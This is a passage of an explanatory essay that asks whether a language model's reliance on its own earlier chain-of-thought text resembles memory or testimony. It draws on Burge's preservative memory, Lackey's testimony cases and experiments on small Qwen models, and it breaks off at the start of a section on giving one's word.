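# Memory or Testimony: How a Language Model's Later Steps Stand to Its Earlier Reasoning Text

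## How a language model comes to rely on text it has already written

A language model is a neural network trained to continue a piece of text. Before they answer a question, many current models write intermediate steps, or reasoning text, which researchers often call a chain of thought. Later steps rely on earlier ones, so an early mistake can make the answer wrong.

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, has two familiar accounts of how a person can rely on a conclusion without working it out again. The person can remember having reached it or take someone else's word for it. Philosophers developed both accounts with people in mind. A language model reads back text it wrote a moment ago, starting afresh each time, and it is not obvious whether this resembles remembering, hearing a report, or neither.

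### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the model over the text so far is called a forward pass. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the pass turns each token into a list of numbers and refines these lists through a stack of layers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some information from other tokens into each token's numbers. This is how a model can connect "it" with "class" in a sentence about a student who chose a class because it was easy. The pass ends by giving a probability to each token that could come next, based on all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability.

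A program then picks a token. Sometimes it takes the most probable one, and often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which engineers call sampling. It attaches the chosen token to the end of the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as a formula, which in plain notation is

S(k+1) = S(k) + new token

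Here S(0) is the user's input, S(k) is the text after k rounds, and the model produces each new token from S(k) alone. Software usually caches the activations, the internal numbers computed in earlier passes, to avoid a lot of repeated work. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in the cache exactly from the text.

Only the text has to survive from one round to the next, but a later pass can also draw on the activations for each earlier position, including those from which an earlier pass picked its token. According to the Alignment Forum post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, the bottleneck is that a result formed in the late layers can get back to the early layers only as a token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token holds at most log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the model has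 layers therefore has to pass through the text.

Suppose a user asks for 47 × 86, and the model writes "47 × 80 = 3760", then "47 × 6 = 282", then "total 4042". For simplicity, suppose also that a single pass writes the total. That pass reads "47 × 6 = 282", which earlier passes produced, and adds 282 to 3760 without needing to multiply 47 by 6 again. If the line had given 292, a model that added correctly would have written 4052. What justifies relying on 282 in that pass?

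A short search turned up no paper from 2025 or 2026 that addresses this question directly. Levy and colleagues come closest. They hold that the tokens exist for the system that created them to use, and a plain-language web page on *State over Tokens* calls the text a tool for the model's future self. That sounds like memory, but their concern is whether people may read the text as an explanation of how the model got its answer. They argue that people may not, and they leave open what would justify a later round in trusting an earlier one.

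### Whether the later step really leans on the earlier one

The question matters only if models use what they have written, and sometimes they don't. Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which models disregarded details of their own reasoning text, or reached right answers after text unrelated to the problem.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Computation, Not Memory*. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a toy file system and the task of archiving the unlocked log files while leaving the locked ones alone. Background events occasionally flipped a lock. The model was told which file had changed but not its new state, so it had to work out the current locks from the history. When Qwen3-8B issued commands without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before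 each command. A row of dots as long as the reasoning did not bring the same benefit. When the experimenters supplied reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the model, in this task at least, acted on that reasoning rather than on its own history.

Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns in view barely helped Qwen3-8B over eight turns if it also reasoned afresh each time, though it did help over sixteen. Without fresh reasoning, old notes could do harm. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 moments at which a correct note recorded a file as unlocked and a new event then locked it. Answering directly, Qwen3-8B still moved the file 31 times with its notes in view, but only 10 times when they had removed the notes. "Memory" in their title means text left in the prompt. This is the engineering sense of the word, and it doesn't settle whether such text is memory in the philosophical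 sense. The multiplication example doesn't cover this kind of error, because a correct note about a lock can go out of date, whereas "47 × 6 = 282" could only have been wrong from the start.

### Memory, testimony and warrant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) distinguishes remembering an event from one's own past, such as speaking at a conference in Budapest, from remembering a fact, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. A model's reliance on "47 × 6 = 282" in its earlier text would be closer to remembering a fact. Memory also connects past experience to present knowledge. If a friend asks how you know that a strange event happened, you might answer that you saw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* points out that this answer is incomplete, because having seen something in the past does not by itself explain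 knowing it now.

In philosophy, testimony occurs whenever one person tells another something, in or out of court, and the other accepts it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains. A visitor who believes a stranger's directions to the station believes on testimony. A belief can also involve both memory and testimony. For example, someone may remember that she visited the CN Tower as a child only because her parents told her about it later. She now holds the belief in memory, but her support for it came from her parents.

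Warrant is whatever makes a belief proper to hold. The philosopher Tyler Burge divides it into justification, which consists in having reasons, and entitlement, which does not. A traveller who has compared the station clock with the timetable is justified in believing that her train is late, and can explain why. A small child who believes his mother when she tells him the soup is hot cannot defend his trust in her, but on a view like Burge's he may still be entitled to it. People need not know what their entitlement rests on, a point that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* makes in discussing another philosopher, Fred Dretske. Many other authors use "justification" for both kinds of warrant.

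### What turns on the answer

The later pass may rely on the line "47 × 6 = 282" either as a person relies on her memory of something she worked out a minute ago or as she would rely on a colleague's report. The philosophers discussed next were writing about people, so any conclusion about the multiplication drawn from their views is an inference.

Some calculation led an earlier pass to write 282. If the line works as memory, that calculation may still support the total even though the later pass does not repeat it, much as a mathematician can use a lemma without proving it again. Burge thinks of memory as passing along something established earlier. *Is Memory Preservation?*, which finds this picture too simple, notes that he thinks of testimony in the same way. So treating the line as testimony does not by itself rule out that the calculation supports the total.

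*About Time (and Place and Memory)* contrasts two views of justification. On the time-slice view, only how things are now directly matters, and past evidence counts only through what it has left behind. On the historical view, the past can count directly, even when a person has forgotten her evidence. A language model is an odd case. A person who forgets her evidence no longer has it, but the later pass recomputes the activations that went into writing 282, as long as the same model reads the same text. How the loop works does not settle whether recomputing those activations amounts to having the reasons again.

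The two answers seem furthest apart on whether we need grounds to trust the source. David Hume held that we properly believe witnesses because we have found that people like them are generally right about such things, and we infer that they are probably right this time. Thomas Reid replied that children trust what people tell them before they have any such experience. Among current authors, Lackey also thinks we need grounds to trust what others say, though she rejects Hume's full view. She imagines finding what looks like a diary in English that an alien has dropped, and thinks it would be gullible to believe it with no idea whether the words mean what they seem to mean. Few people demand such grounds for trusting memory. If I seem to remember locking the door, that is normally some reason to think I did.

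On the memory answer, the later pass is entitled to continue from 282 unless there is evidence against the line. On Hume's version of the testimony answer, it would need something like a record of how often this source gets small multiplications right. Developers could measure that, but it is much less clear whether the later pass has such a record that it can use. On Reid's version it needs no record, which makes the testimony answer nearly the same as the memory answer.

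Rereading its own earlier answer gives a model no new evidence that the answer is correct, whereas another person's report might, because it might be independent. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates for 47 × 6, and a calculation finds the right one nine times in ten and otherwise lands on any of the other nine with equal chance. If the model has written one line giving 282, that answer is correct with probability 0.9, and rereading the line doesn't change the probability. If a second, independent calculation also gives 282, the probability rises to about 0.999. A model that treats its own earlier line as a second person's confirmation counts the same calculation twice.

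Some philosophers hold that memory can add support for a belief. The Brains Blog's *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019) discusses Kourken Michaelian's defence of this idea, which uses cases where people remember slightly more of a scene than they saw, such as a row of rubbish bins continuing along a fence. The extra support in these cases is for something new, the unseen part of the row. Recalling the scene again does not make the original sight more trustworthy.

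The encyclopedia article on testimony describes 2006 work by Green, who would doubt that it matters much whether we call this reliance memory or testimony. Memory becomes testimony if we treat a person's earlier self as someone else who left a message, and testimony becomes memory if we treat a witness as our agent, whose acts count as our own. Green claims that neither change alters the structure of the explanation for why the belief is in good standing. Critics can answer that relying on one's own earlier efforts is simply different from relying on someone else's. The dispute is rather abstract for people, because hardly anyone regards yesterday's self as a stranger. But both descriptions fit a language model easily, because its passes are separate runs of the same network.

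### What the loop leaves open

The generation loop alone does not settle whether a model's earlier text serves as memory or testimony. Someone might argue that it is testimony because only text passes between the runs, so each run is like a stranger reading a note. Someone else might argue that it is memory because the same network wrote the text and reads it. Both arguments move from what the mechanism does to what justifies the reliance, and both rely on an unstated assumption about who, if anyone, is doing the reasoning.

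That last question has several possible answers. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for what a user talks to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model spread over machines, or a thread that connects the successive parts of one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. On that view, the line and the total belong to one reasoner. If the reasoner were the hardware, it would change whenever the conversation moved to another server.

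Knowing who the reasoner is would not settle what justifies relying on the earlier text. A person can have good grounds to distrust her own earlier work. And if a user inserted "47 × 6 = 292" into the model's reply, the model would compute its next words in the same way, because the computation depends on the text, whoever wrote it.

The loop also doesn't guarantee that the line means the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, writing each one with ten added and subtracting ten whenever it reads one back. The program depends entirely on its own notes, but a reader who took "24" at face value would misread it, because it stands for 14. Levy and colleagues also allow that training on ordinary language may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense, but they leave the question open. Testimony usually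 means accepting what somebody said, so the testimony answer requires the model to rely on the ordinary meaning of its text. Mouseli and Moayedi's swapped reasoning suggests that it often does.

### Whether a model believes anything

Researchers dispute whether words like "reasoner" and "belief" apply to language models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) points out that a language model is strictly a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, and does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. He finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to something so passive, but more fitting as the systems built on it grow richer. Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs. Millière and Buckner report positions ranging from treating such talk as a category mistake to taking it literally, and place Goldstein and Levinstein in between. Goldstein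 and Levinstein find good evidence that models have internal representations but doubt that these amount to belief, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Attempts to detect beliefs from a model's internal activity have also had problems. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes, small classifiers trained to tell truth from falsehood using a model's activations, and found that some did worse than chance on negations of their training sentences.

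Boghossian's account of reasoning makes the difficulty worse, because it requires a reasoner to take her premises to support her conclusion. If a model has no attitudes, it cannot do that, so by this standard the later pass is not reasoning from 282. Other philosophers think the requirement is too intellectually demanding, since it would also rule out much unconscious and animal reasoning.

A weaker reading of the question avoids the dispute because it doesn't require the system to believe anything. The question is then under what conditions it is reasonable for a system that writes steps and reads them back to continue from an earlier step, and whether those conditions are more like the ones philosophers set for memory or the ones they set for testimony. On this reading, saying that the later pass "may rely" on 282 means that relying on lines like it is a sound policy for this system when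 there is no sign of a problem.

On the weaker reading, Burge's notion of justification is hard to apply to a language model. Justification in his sense consists in having reasons, and it is unclear what that would mean for a system without attitudes. Entitlement is easier to apply, because even in people it does not depend on being able to state one's grounds. This difference is an inference from Burge's definitions, not a claim he makes about language models.

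## A mathematician relying on earlier steps of a long proof

A long proof can run to hundreds of steps, too many to hold in mind at once. By step 90, a mathematician may no longer see why step 12 is true, and she uses it only because she remembers working it out. Descartes noticed this difficulty in the 1620s. He thought that we grasp the simplest truths at a glance, by what he called intuition, but that a long deduction has to take its certainty from memory.

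Burge (1993), in *Content preservation*, begins with Descartes, who admitted that long deductions go wrong more often than intuition does but still thought that whatever people deduce from evident mathematical premises is certain. Burge leaves certainty aside but agrees that the mathematician knows her theorem a priori, meaning that the support for it does not come from the senses. People know a priori that 5 + 7 = 12, but they have to look at a car to know that it needs washing. An a priori belief can still be false. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that Burge even allows experience to overturn one, for instance by showing that the believer was not thinking normally.

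Burge has to explain how the theorem can be known a priori when the proof depends on memory. Memory sometimes fails, and people learn from experience how often, so knowledge of the theorem might seem to rest partly on experience. His explanation is useful here because the pass that adds 282 to 3760 is in much the same position as the mathematician at step 90.

### Memory that adds no support

Burge distinguishes three forms of memory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. Suppose that step 12 shows a number n to be odd, and that the mathematician worked this out on a train. If she recalls the journey and the moment the idea came to her, she has an experiential memory, or memory of an event. If she recalls that Euler proved a similar result, she has a substantive content memory, or memory of a fact. When she writes "since n is odd" at step 90, without thinking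 about the train or about having proved anything, she relies on purely preservative memory, which keeps an earlier thought, with its warrant and her attitude towards it, so that she can use it later.

In a passage quoted in Christensen and Kornblith's *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997), Burge writes that memory supplies the links of the demonstration itself and no propositions about memory, the reasoner or the past. On his view, then, the mathematician's reasoning at step 90 has no hidden premises such as "I remember showing that n is odd" or "What I remember showing is usually true". He grants that memory can fail. But if this meant that a justification had to mention memory, every justification would have to mention it, because even a two-line argument takes time, and Burge finds that unacceptable.

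Adding premises about her memory would not free the mathematician from relying on it. Combining "I remember showing that n is odd" with a premise about how good her memory is takes time, and meanwhile she has to remember the premise she started with. In *Is Memory Preservation?*, Mohan Matthen suggests that the permission to use what one seems to remember could be like a rule of deduction, which governs a proof without being one of its lines.

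On this view, all the support for the theorem comes from the premises and the mathematician's skill at inference. Her memory has to work for that support to reach the conclusion, but it adds no support of its own. She does need premises about her memory when she has a special reason to doubt it. If she had a high fever on the train, she may have to ask whether she can trust what she remembers of step 12, and then her theorem rests partly on experience.

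### Steps marked as one's own

Burge added a condition in "Memory and Persons" (2003), arguing that a reasoner can rely on an earlier step only if her memory marks it as hers. This mark is more basic than a thought such as "I was the one who proved this", and animals have it too. A dog may remember a place as where its own bone is, which ties the memory to the dog's point of view, needs and goals.

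The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Burge finds the same feature in several kinds of mental activity. If you intend to post a letter and somebody else posts one like it, you have not done what you intended, and to keep track of this you must remember the intention as your own. He argues that relying on an earlier step in reasoning cannot support the conclusion if nothing ties the step to the reasoner. She would have to acquire a warrant for the step again each time she used it, which would make reasoning over time impossible. Burge uses a similar point against philosophers who try to explain personal identity through quasi-memory, a state like memory that need not concern one's own past.

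An example shows why the mark might matter. Suppose the mathematician finds "n is odd" in the margin of her notes, in handwriting she does not recognise. The line may be true, and she may have some right to accept it, but not because she worked it out. She needs another warrant, and Burge's account of relying on other people's words describes one she could have.

### Taking someone else's word for a theorem

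According to Burge's Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to accept something as true if it is presented to them as true and they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge therefore agrees with Reid, against Hume, that hearers don't first need evidence about the speaker.

Burge argues for the principle in three steps: speech and writing are signs of thought about how things are, such thought is a sign of a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. He thinks all of this follows from the nature of reason, without any survey of how often people are right. The conclusion is only a presumption, so a good reason for doubt removes it.

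But rational people sometimes lie, a problem Burge addresses. As Graham (2016) reconstructs his answer in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reason has the function of presenting truth, whatever the speaker's private interests. A liar may rationally pursue her interests, but she goes against this function, so she is not rational in every respect. Without a special reason for suspicion, a hearer may presume that a rational speaker is not lying.

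Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that the nature of reason guarantees it. A thing can have a function without usually fulfilling it. Camouflage may fool predators only occasionally, and most of a rabbit's alarms may be false. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth, it doesn't follow that reasoners usually present it. Graham also points out that people rely on perception for much of what they tell each other, and that by 2003 Burge had stopped claiming that the nature of perception guarantees its reliability. This last doubt matters less for a line of arithmetic, because nobody needs perception to learn it.

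In 1993 Burge went further and claimed that people can know a theorem a priori by being told it. He thought most of us once knew Pythagoras's theorem this way. Graham gives the example of Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, who has no other reason to believe it. On the 1993 view, Rick then knows it a priori too. But if Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, her knowledge depends on experience, because his does.

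Graham identifies two sources of support for Rick's belief. Rick has a new warrant of his own, because accepting what people say is a reliable way of forming beliefs in normal conditions. That warrant isn't enough for knowledge, so he also depends on Sally's grounds, which he never sees. Testimony passes on the force of those grounds, as preservative memory does for the mathematician's earlier grounds, but memory gives the mathematician no new warrant. If she merely guessed at step 12, all she has at step 90 is a remembered guess. Rick, however, can be warranted in believing Sally even if Sally merely guessed, although he then wouldn't know that 65,537 is prime.

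This difference matters for the line "47 × 6 = 282". Suppose an earlier pass produced 282 by luck, without really calculating it. If the line works as Burge's kind of memory, the later pass has no warrant for using it. If it works as testimony, the later pass may still have a warrant, though not enough for knowledge. Testimony is therefore the more permissive account in this case, although one might expect memory to be.

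### What Burge took back

Burge later decided he had been wrong about a priori knowledge from testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 2013 explanation, and Graham dates the change of mind to 2011 at the latest.

Burge's earlier view was that hearing or seeing words only triggers the hearer's understanding, much as a diagram can help someone see why a theorem is true. Christensen and Kornblith had objected that if you learn you hallucinated the diagram, you can still follow the proof, but if Ben learns that he hallucinated Mary telling him about a stop sign on the corner, he loses his reason to believe the sign is there. His reason depends on Mary having said so, which he knows by hearing her.

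According to the encyclopedia, none of the critics had found the problem that changed Burge's mind. He had noticed that a hearer's warrant can sometimes survive even when she fails to perceive the utterance correctly, and he had concluded that the warrant did not depend on perception. He came to think that it survives only because people presume, on a massive scale, that perception is reliable. The warrant therefore does depend on perception, and what people learn from others rests at least slightly on experience. He still holds that a hearer normally accepts what she understands without inferring it from anything, and is entitled to.

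The change removes part of the likeness between memory and testimony. A mathematician who reaches a theorem through her own remembered steps can know it a priori, but someone who hears it from her cannot. Which of them a language model resembles is harder to say, because the model has no eyes or ears. Graham describes a similar thought experiment of Burge's, in which assertions pass from one mind to another through some physical medium without the recipient seeing or hearing anything. Burge thinks such recipients could gain knowledge if the route were a natural and reliable part of their ability to understand others. Malmgren, another critic, replied that it isn't clear whether our notion of testimony applies to creatures that communicate so differently from us, a doubt that also applies to a model reading its own tokens.

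### Understanding words and using a remembered step

Burge's 1993 view also required hearers to understand some assertions just by knowing the language. "2 is a prime number" may be an example, since a hearer does not have to know who is speaking or what the speaker is pointing at. Anne Bezuidenhout questions the comparison between speech and memory in *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998). As Graham explains the issue, the conventional meaning of words often doesn't settle what a speaker means by them, so a hearer may need background knowledge even in cases that look simple. Understanding would then involve more than receiving a finished thought. The difficulty is smaller for an equation than for most sentences, but a reader of "47 × 6 = 282" still has to work out whether the writer is stating a result or trying one out.

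Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, draws a sharper contrast. She imagines a case in which John says something and you hear and understand him, but your belief that he said it rests only on an unrelated hunch. Your belief in what he said then seems badly supported. So a belief about what the speaker said provides some of the support, and in ordinary cases this belief comes from hearing. She thinks adults go on to infer that John said it because he believes it, and that he believes it because it is true. Small children may go straight from "John said it" to believing it, but they too start from what they heard.

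Malmgren thinks memory in a proof is different. The mathematician normally just uses step 12, without any belief about what she remembers. As long as she does remember it and has no reason for doubt, its warrant carries over to the later steps, even if she has forgotten how she proved it and doesn't know that she remembers it.

This suggests a question about mechanism in a language model. The later pass might first form something like "the text says that 47 × 6 is 282" and then evaluate whether to accept it, or it might simply add 282. The output would be 4042 either way, so researchers would have to examine the activations or how the model responds to evidence against the line. Knowing that the pass reads text doesn't settle which process occurs, because the text may be just the form in which the model keeps a step available.

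### Whether memory preserves anything

Burge's account of the mathematician depends on memory preserving her thoughts, and Christensen and Kornblith doubt that memory works as he needs. They imagine Annie, who remembers Pythagoras's theorem but not how she learned it. She may have followed a proof, taken her teacher's word for it, or heard it from another student and decided that he wasn't lying. If her belief is not a priori even if she learned it by following a proof, then relying on memory does keep knowledge from being a priori. If her belief is a priori however she learned it, then so are most of her other remembered beliefs, such as her belief that George Washington was president.

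The remaining option is that whether Annie's belief is justified a priori depends on her history. Christensen and Kornblith find this uncomfortable, because two people could then have exactly the same beliefs, reasons and abilities today, and only the one who did the proof 20 years ago would be justified a priori. They admit that this doesn't refute Burge. He replied in *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997), where, as Graham reports, he accepts the historical option. On this view, preservative memory doesn't change whether a warrant is a priori or empirical.

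Christensen and Kornblith also object that human memory does not simply store beliefs and return them unchanged. Psychologists find that people's other beliefs affect how they take in, keep and recall a memory. Christensen and Kornblith compare Sophie and Sam, who both believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Each learned this for good reasons that they have since forgotten, and each still remembers it only because it fits with their other beliefs about the Vikings. Sophie got those other beliefs from an excellent course, but Sam got his from a crackpot book that claims the Vikings invented the light bulb and takes no position on whether they came before Columbus. Even so, Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. The beliefs that help someone retain a memory therefore seem to affect its warrant, which they could not do if memory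 merely preserved that warrant.

They don't conclude that experience supports every remembered mathematical belief. They say that how many it supports is an empirical question that will be hard to answer. Their examples also concern beliefs that people have kept for years, while the mathematician may have proved step 12 ten minutes ago. It isn't obvious that her other beliefs do much to maintain her belief in that step over so short a time.

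Matthen's objection is more fundamental. He thinks that memory doesn't preserve beliefs at all, only traces from which the mind constructs a belief when it needs one. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at Lumière, a restaurant in Vancouver. When a friend told him that this was no longer so, he forgot nothing, but he now believed that Feenie used to be the chef, so the same trace had led to a different belief. Matthen thinks that even remembering "7 + 5 = 12" involves updating, although the update only takes into account that arithmetical sentences always express the same proposition. He also accepts that there is a short-lived store that keeps experience more or less as it was, and he suggests that it may explain how people grasp a proof. This would help Burge with short proofs but not with proofs that take hours.

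A defender of Burge can answer by explaining how memory might preserve content without making an exact copy. In "Mary found a key, and it opened the door", the word "it" takes its reference from the earlier words without describing the key again. Perhaps a thought can likewise take its content from an earlier thought, so that "n is odd" at step 90 means what it meant at step 12 because the later thought refers back to the earlier one. This would explain how the step keeps its content, but it does less to answer the point about Sam, whose belief kept its content and, in Christensen and Kornblith's view, still lost its warrant.

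### A hundred steps

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and the mathematician keeps each of them correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that she has kept all of them correctly is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. If she keeps each step with probability 0.999, it is about 0.90. At 0.99 per step, the probability of having everything right falls below one half at the 69th step. (A wrong step can still happen to lead to a true conclusion, so 0.37 is the chance that the proof is intact, not the chance that the theorem is true.)

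Burge could say that these numbers measure how often such reasoning succeeds, not how well supported it is when it does. On his view, a purely preservative process changes neither the kind nor the strength of a warrant. If the mathematician's memory has worked this time, the full warrant of every step carries over to the conclusion, even if another mathematician's memory would have failed.

Christensen and Kornblith question whether there is a deep difference between relying on a premise and relying on a process whose reliability that premise asserts. The example gives their doubt some support. Suppose the mathematician added to her proof the premise "I have kept all 100 steps correctly". This premise has a probability of 0.37, so nobody would think the proof on its own supported the theorem well. She can hardly be in a better position if she leaves the premise out.

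Burge's own theory also gives him a reason to worry. He holds that a warrant requires an ability that is reliable in normal conditions. Graham calls an ability reliable if it succeeds more often than not, so for him a baseball player who hits over .350 is valuable but not reliable. A memory that keeps a proof intact 37 times in 100 isn't reliable by this standard either. Burge might reply that the relevant ability is keeping a single step, which succeeds 99 times in 100. Then the mathematician would be warranted in believing each step but would have good reason to expect a mistake somewhere among them. If she knew the odds, it is hard to see how she could be warranted in trusting the whole proof. So the critics seem to be right that long chains can lower the warrant as well as the chance of success, at least for a reasoner who knows how often her memory fails.

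The obvious remedy is to check the proof again. If the mathematician catches nine slips out of ten, her error rate per step drops from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance that the proof has no slips rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Descartes similarly recommended going through a chain of deductions repeatedly, until one hardly needed to rely on memory.

A language model's text does not lose steps in this way, because tokens don't change once written. But the model can still make mistakes when it writes the steps. If it writes each of 100 steps correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that they are all correct is again about 0.37. Preserving the text perfectly also preserves these mistakes.

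### When a machine did the work

Mathematicians also rely on steps that no person has carried out. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer check more cases than people could reasonably check by hand. Burge's 1998 paper on such proofs, "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds", extends his work on interlocution.

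The Acceptance Principle doesn't fit a computer's output easily. The output is intelligible and presents something as true, but few people think the program has beliefs or reasons, so inferring a rational source from intelligible words looks doubtful. There are two possible replies. The rational source may be the people who wrote the program, since they reasoned about what its output would mean. Alternatively, the program itself may be enough. Burge's general principle covers "rational sources, or resources for reason", and the resources include memory and perception, which have no beliefs either. A program that checks cases correctly could plausibly be another such resource. Either way, Burge's later change of mind suggests that the mathematician's knowledge would be partly empirical, because she has to read the output.

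Christensen and Kornblith compare learning from people with learning from clocks. Ben can learn that it is three o'clock by asking Mary or by looking at a clock. He normally makes no conscious inference in either case, and both Mary's words and the clock's numerals get their meaning from convention. Christensen and Kornblith find no important difference in how perception supports the two beliefs. If they are right, whether a machine is a good instrument for the job may matter more than whether it counts as a rational source.

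The programmers of a case-checker can give an argument that its output will be correct, but nobody can give a comparable argument for a language model that multiplies by continuing text. The model's sentences are also intelligible whether or not they are true, so their intelligibility is only weak evidence of truth. A person who relies on its output therefore needs support from its record on problems like 47 × 6, much as in Hume's account of testimony. It doesn't follow that the model's later pass needs such a record too. On Burge's view, the mathematician at step 90 must be reliable but needs no record of her own reliability.

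### What survives in the line "47 × 6 = 282"

Burge's preservative memory keeps a thought together with the thinker's attitude towards it, its warrant and a mark of whose thought it is. A model's later pass does receive the earlier characters unchanged, so the Hall of Records is a fairly good picture of the text in a model's reply, though a poor one of human memory. Losses occur before the text is stored, when an earlier pass has to put its result into tokens, and afterwards, when the later pass has to find the right number and use it correctly.

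It is less clear that the text preserves the attitude. Suppose, for simplicity, that 282 is a single token, and that the earlier pass gave it a probability of 0.7 and gave 292 a probability of 0.2. With sampling, the program will write 292 one time in five. Either number would appear in a plain equation, with no sign that the other was possible. A mathematician who keeps step 12 in mind keeps a judgement she made. Here the network produced probabilities and a random draw selected a number, so it is unclear that anything made a judgement for the text to preserve. Some sign of the earlier uncertainty may still reach the later pass through the activations. Matthen's traces are a better comparison than Burge's preserved judgements, since the later pass has to compute something from what remains.

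The line can keep its warrant only if it had one. On the weaker reading, which doesn't require the model to have beliefs, the nearest thing to a warrant is the model's reliability at products like 47 × 6 when nothing is interfering. If the model is reliable, the later pass can rely on 282 as the mathematician relies on step 12. But if it gets such products right only half the time, the line has little warrant to preserve, even if the text preserves the line exactly.

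The mark of ownership is the hardest part to find. In a chat, special markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and the line is in the model's turn. Training may teach a model to treat text there differently from text in the user's turn. But Burge's mark belongs to the memory itself and ties it to a point of view with its own needs and goals. A turn marker only shows where text is in the conversation, and it would be the same if a user had inserted the line there.

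## A teacher who does not believe what she teaches

If nothing in the text marks "47 × 6 = 282" as the later pass's own work, testimony may be an easier comparison than memory in one respect, because a hearer can accept a statement she had no part in making. But philosophers have mostly thought that a speaker must have knowledge to pass it on, and it is hard to say what knowledge, if any, an earlier pass has.

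### Passing on what one knows

According to the transmission account, a speaker's knowledge passes to the hearer through testimony. The account combines two claims:

- A hearer comes to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it.
- If the speaker knows it, and the hearer accepts it on her word without any reason for doubt, the hearer comes to know it too.

Suppose Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open. Sam now knows it too if she has just seen patients going in, but not if she is guessing, even if the clinic happens to be open.

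Burge, David Owens, Michael Welbourne and Frederick Schmitt all defend some version of this. Burge applies the first claim to knowledge but not to warrant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on testimony, other philosophers weaken the first claim to require only that somebody knows the thing without having heard it from anyone else.

Much of the account's appeal comes from comparing testimony with memory. Michael Dummett thought that both keep or pass on knowledge first gained in some other way. Schmitt argues that if the reasons I had yesterday can still support my belief today, then Penny's reasons can support Sam's belief, even if he never learns what they are. Elizabeth Fricker argues for the first claim differently. She thinks that taking someone's word for something means taking her to be expressing knowledge, so a hearer who believes an ignorant speaker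 relies on a mistake.

If the account is right, testimony spreads knowledge within a community but never adds to the total. Alvin Plantinga said that this would make testimony "a second-class citizen of the epistemic republic".

### A lesson and a lie

Lackey (2008), in *Learning From Words*, attacks the transmission account. Her best-known case, first published in 1999, is about Stella, a devout Christian teacher who does not believe in evolution. Her school board requires her to teach it, and she teaches it accurately. Her pupils believe the lesson. Stella doesn't know that humans evolved from earlier species, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey thinks the pupils do know it, and that they learned it from Stella.

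In another case, a consistent liar mistakes every zebra she sees for an elephant, but compulsively says "zebra" whenever she thinks she has seen an elephant. She makes similar paired errors about other animals. Her beliefs about the animals are therefore false but her reports are true, and Lackey thinks listeners can learn from her which animals are nearby.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways to resist such cases. A defender of transmission can deny that the hearer knows, insist that the speaker does know, or deny that the hearer's belief comes from that speaker's testimony. Robert Audi responds to Stella's case in the first way. He doubts that pupils can get knowledge by taking the word of someone who will deceive them to keep her job. Finding out what she really thinks would startle them, but it may only give them a new reason for doubt, so it doesn't follow that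 they lacked knowledge before. The liar's case is easier to resist, since it is natural to think that a listener would need to know about her strange condition before he could learn anything from her.

The third way also has some force against Stella's case. If she only repeats what the board has approved, then perhaps the board is the real speaker, and the board does know. The weakened version of the first claim gives the same result, because the biologists behind the textbook know that humans evolved. A small change to the case avoids both replies. Suppose Stella digs up a fossil that nobody has seen before, works out its age correctly by the textbook method, and tells the class the age without believing it. If the pupils learn the age from her, they are the first people to know it.

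Philosophy Now's review of *Learning from Words* calls the position Lackey rejects the belief view, on which sentences are merely a means for speakers to express their private beliefs. She replaces it with the statement view, on which hearers learn by understanding and accepting a speaker's words. Hearers can then learn from Stella because her statements are a reliable guide to the truth, even though her beliefs are not.

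Lackey also rejects the second claim of the transmission account. Suppose a shop assistant knows that the shop opens on Sunday, but would have said so to get a caller off the phone even if it were closed. The caller accepts the answer and has no reason to doubt it, but the assistant's knowledge does little to support the caller's belief.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Learning from Words* mentions an appendix in which Lackey argues that memory can create knowledge too. If that is right, Dummett's comparison of testimony with memory no longer supports the transmission view. A person's belief may fall short of knowledge because there is good but misleading evidence against it. If that evidence is later discredited and she still holds the belief from memory, it may become knowledge, although she has learned nothing new in its favour.

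### Giving one's word

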